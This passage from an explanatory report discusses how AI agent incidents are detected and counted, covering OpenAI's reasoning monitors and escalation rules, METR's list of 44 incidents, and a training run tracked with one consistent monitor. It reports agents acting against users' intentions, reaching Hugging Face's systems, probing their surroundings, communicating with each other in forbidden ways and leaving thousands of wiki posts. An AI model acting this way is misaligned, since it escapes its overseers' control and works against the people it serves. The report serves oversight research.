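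OpenAI also changed how it finds and reports incidents. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a monitor flags a dangerous action, it automatically alerts researchers and security staff. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. New rules also specify when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The message board that one team noticed in May would now probably be recorded as an incident straight away.

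Such changes raise the number of known incidents even if the agents behave as before. Suppose a company's agents seriously misbehave 1,000 times a year, and its monitors cover 5% of their work and catch every case in that 5%, or 50 cases. If the company extends the monitors to 90% of the work, it will learn of 900. Even if better training halved the misconduct, the company would still find 450 cases, nine times as many as before. Publishing a larger share of the cases would raise the public count further.

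Such failures may already be happening on a large scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many might never have been found if nobody had reviewed the logs.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's recent system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, 18 from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's higher count than OpenAI's may reflect fuller reporting rather than worse behavior, since its system cards describe individual incidents in unusual detail. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, but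 METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies kept private or never caught.

The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. In September 2026, outsiders uncovered roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a wiki. A database could reasonably record these as one incident or as thousands. The OECD's monitor recorded the Observatory's entire July total as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A count based only on companies' own disclosures could have missed the wiki posts, because outsiders found them.

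A company can avoid much of this problem by applying the same monitor to old and new records. OpenAI did so for a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. As training went on, agents probed the systems around them more often, and severe cases of forbidden communication between agents became more common. Because OpenAI used the same kind of monitor throughout the run, these increases probably reflect worse conduct by the model rather than better detection.
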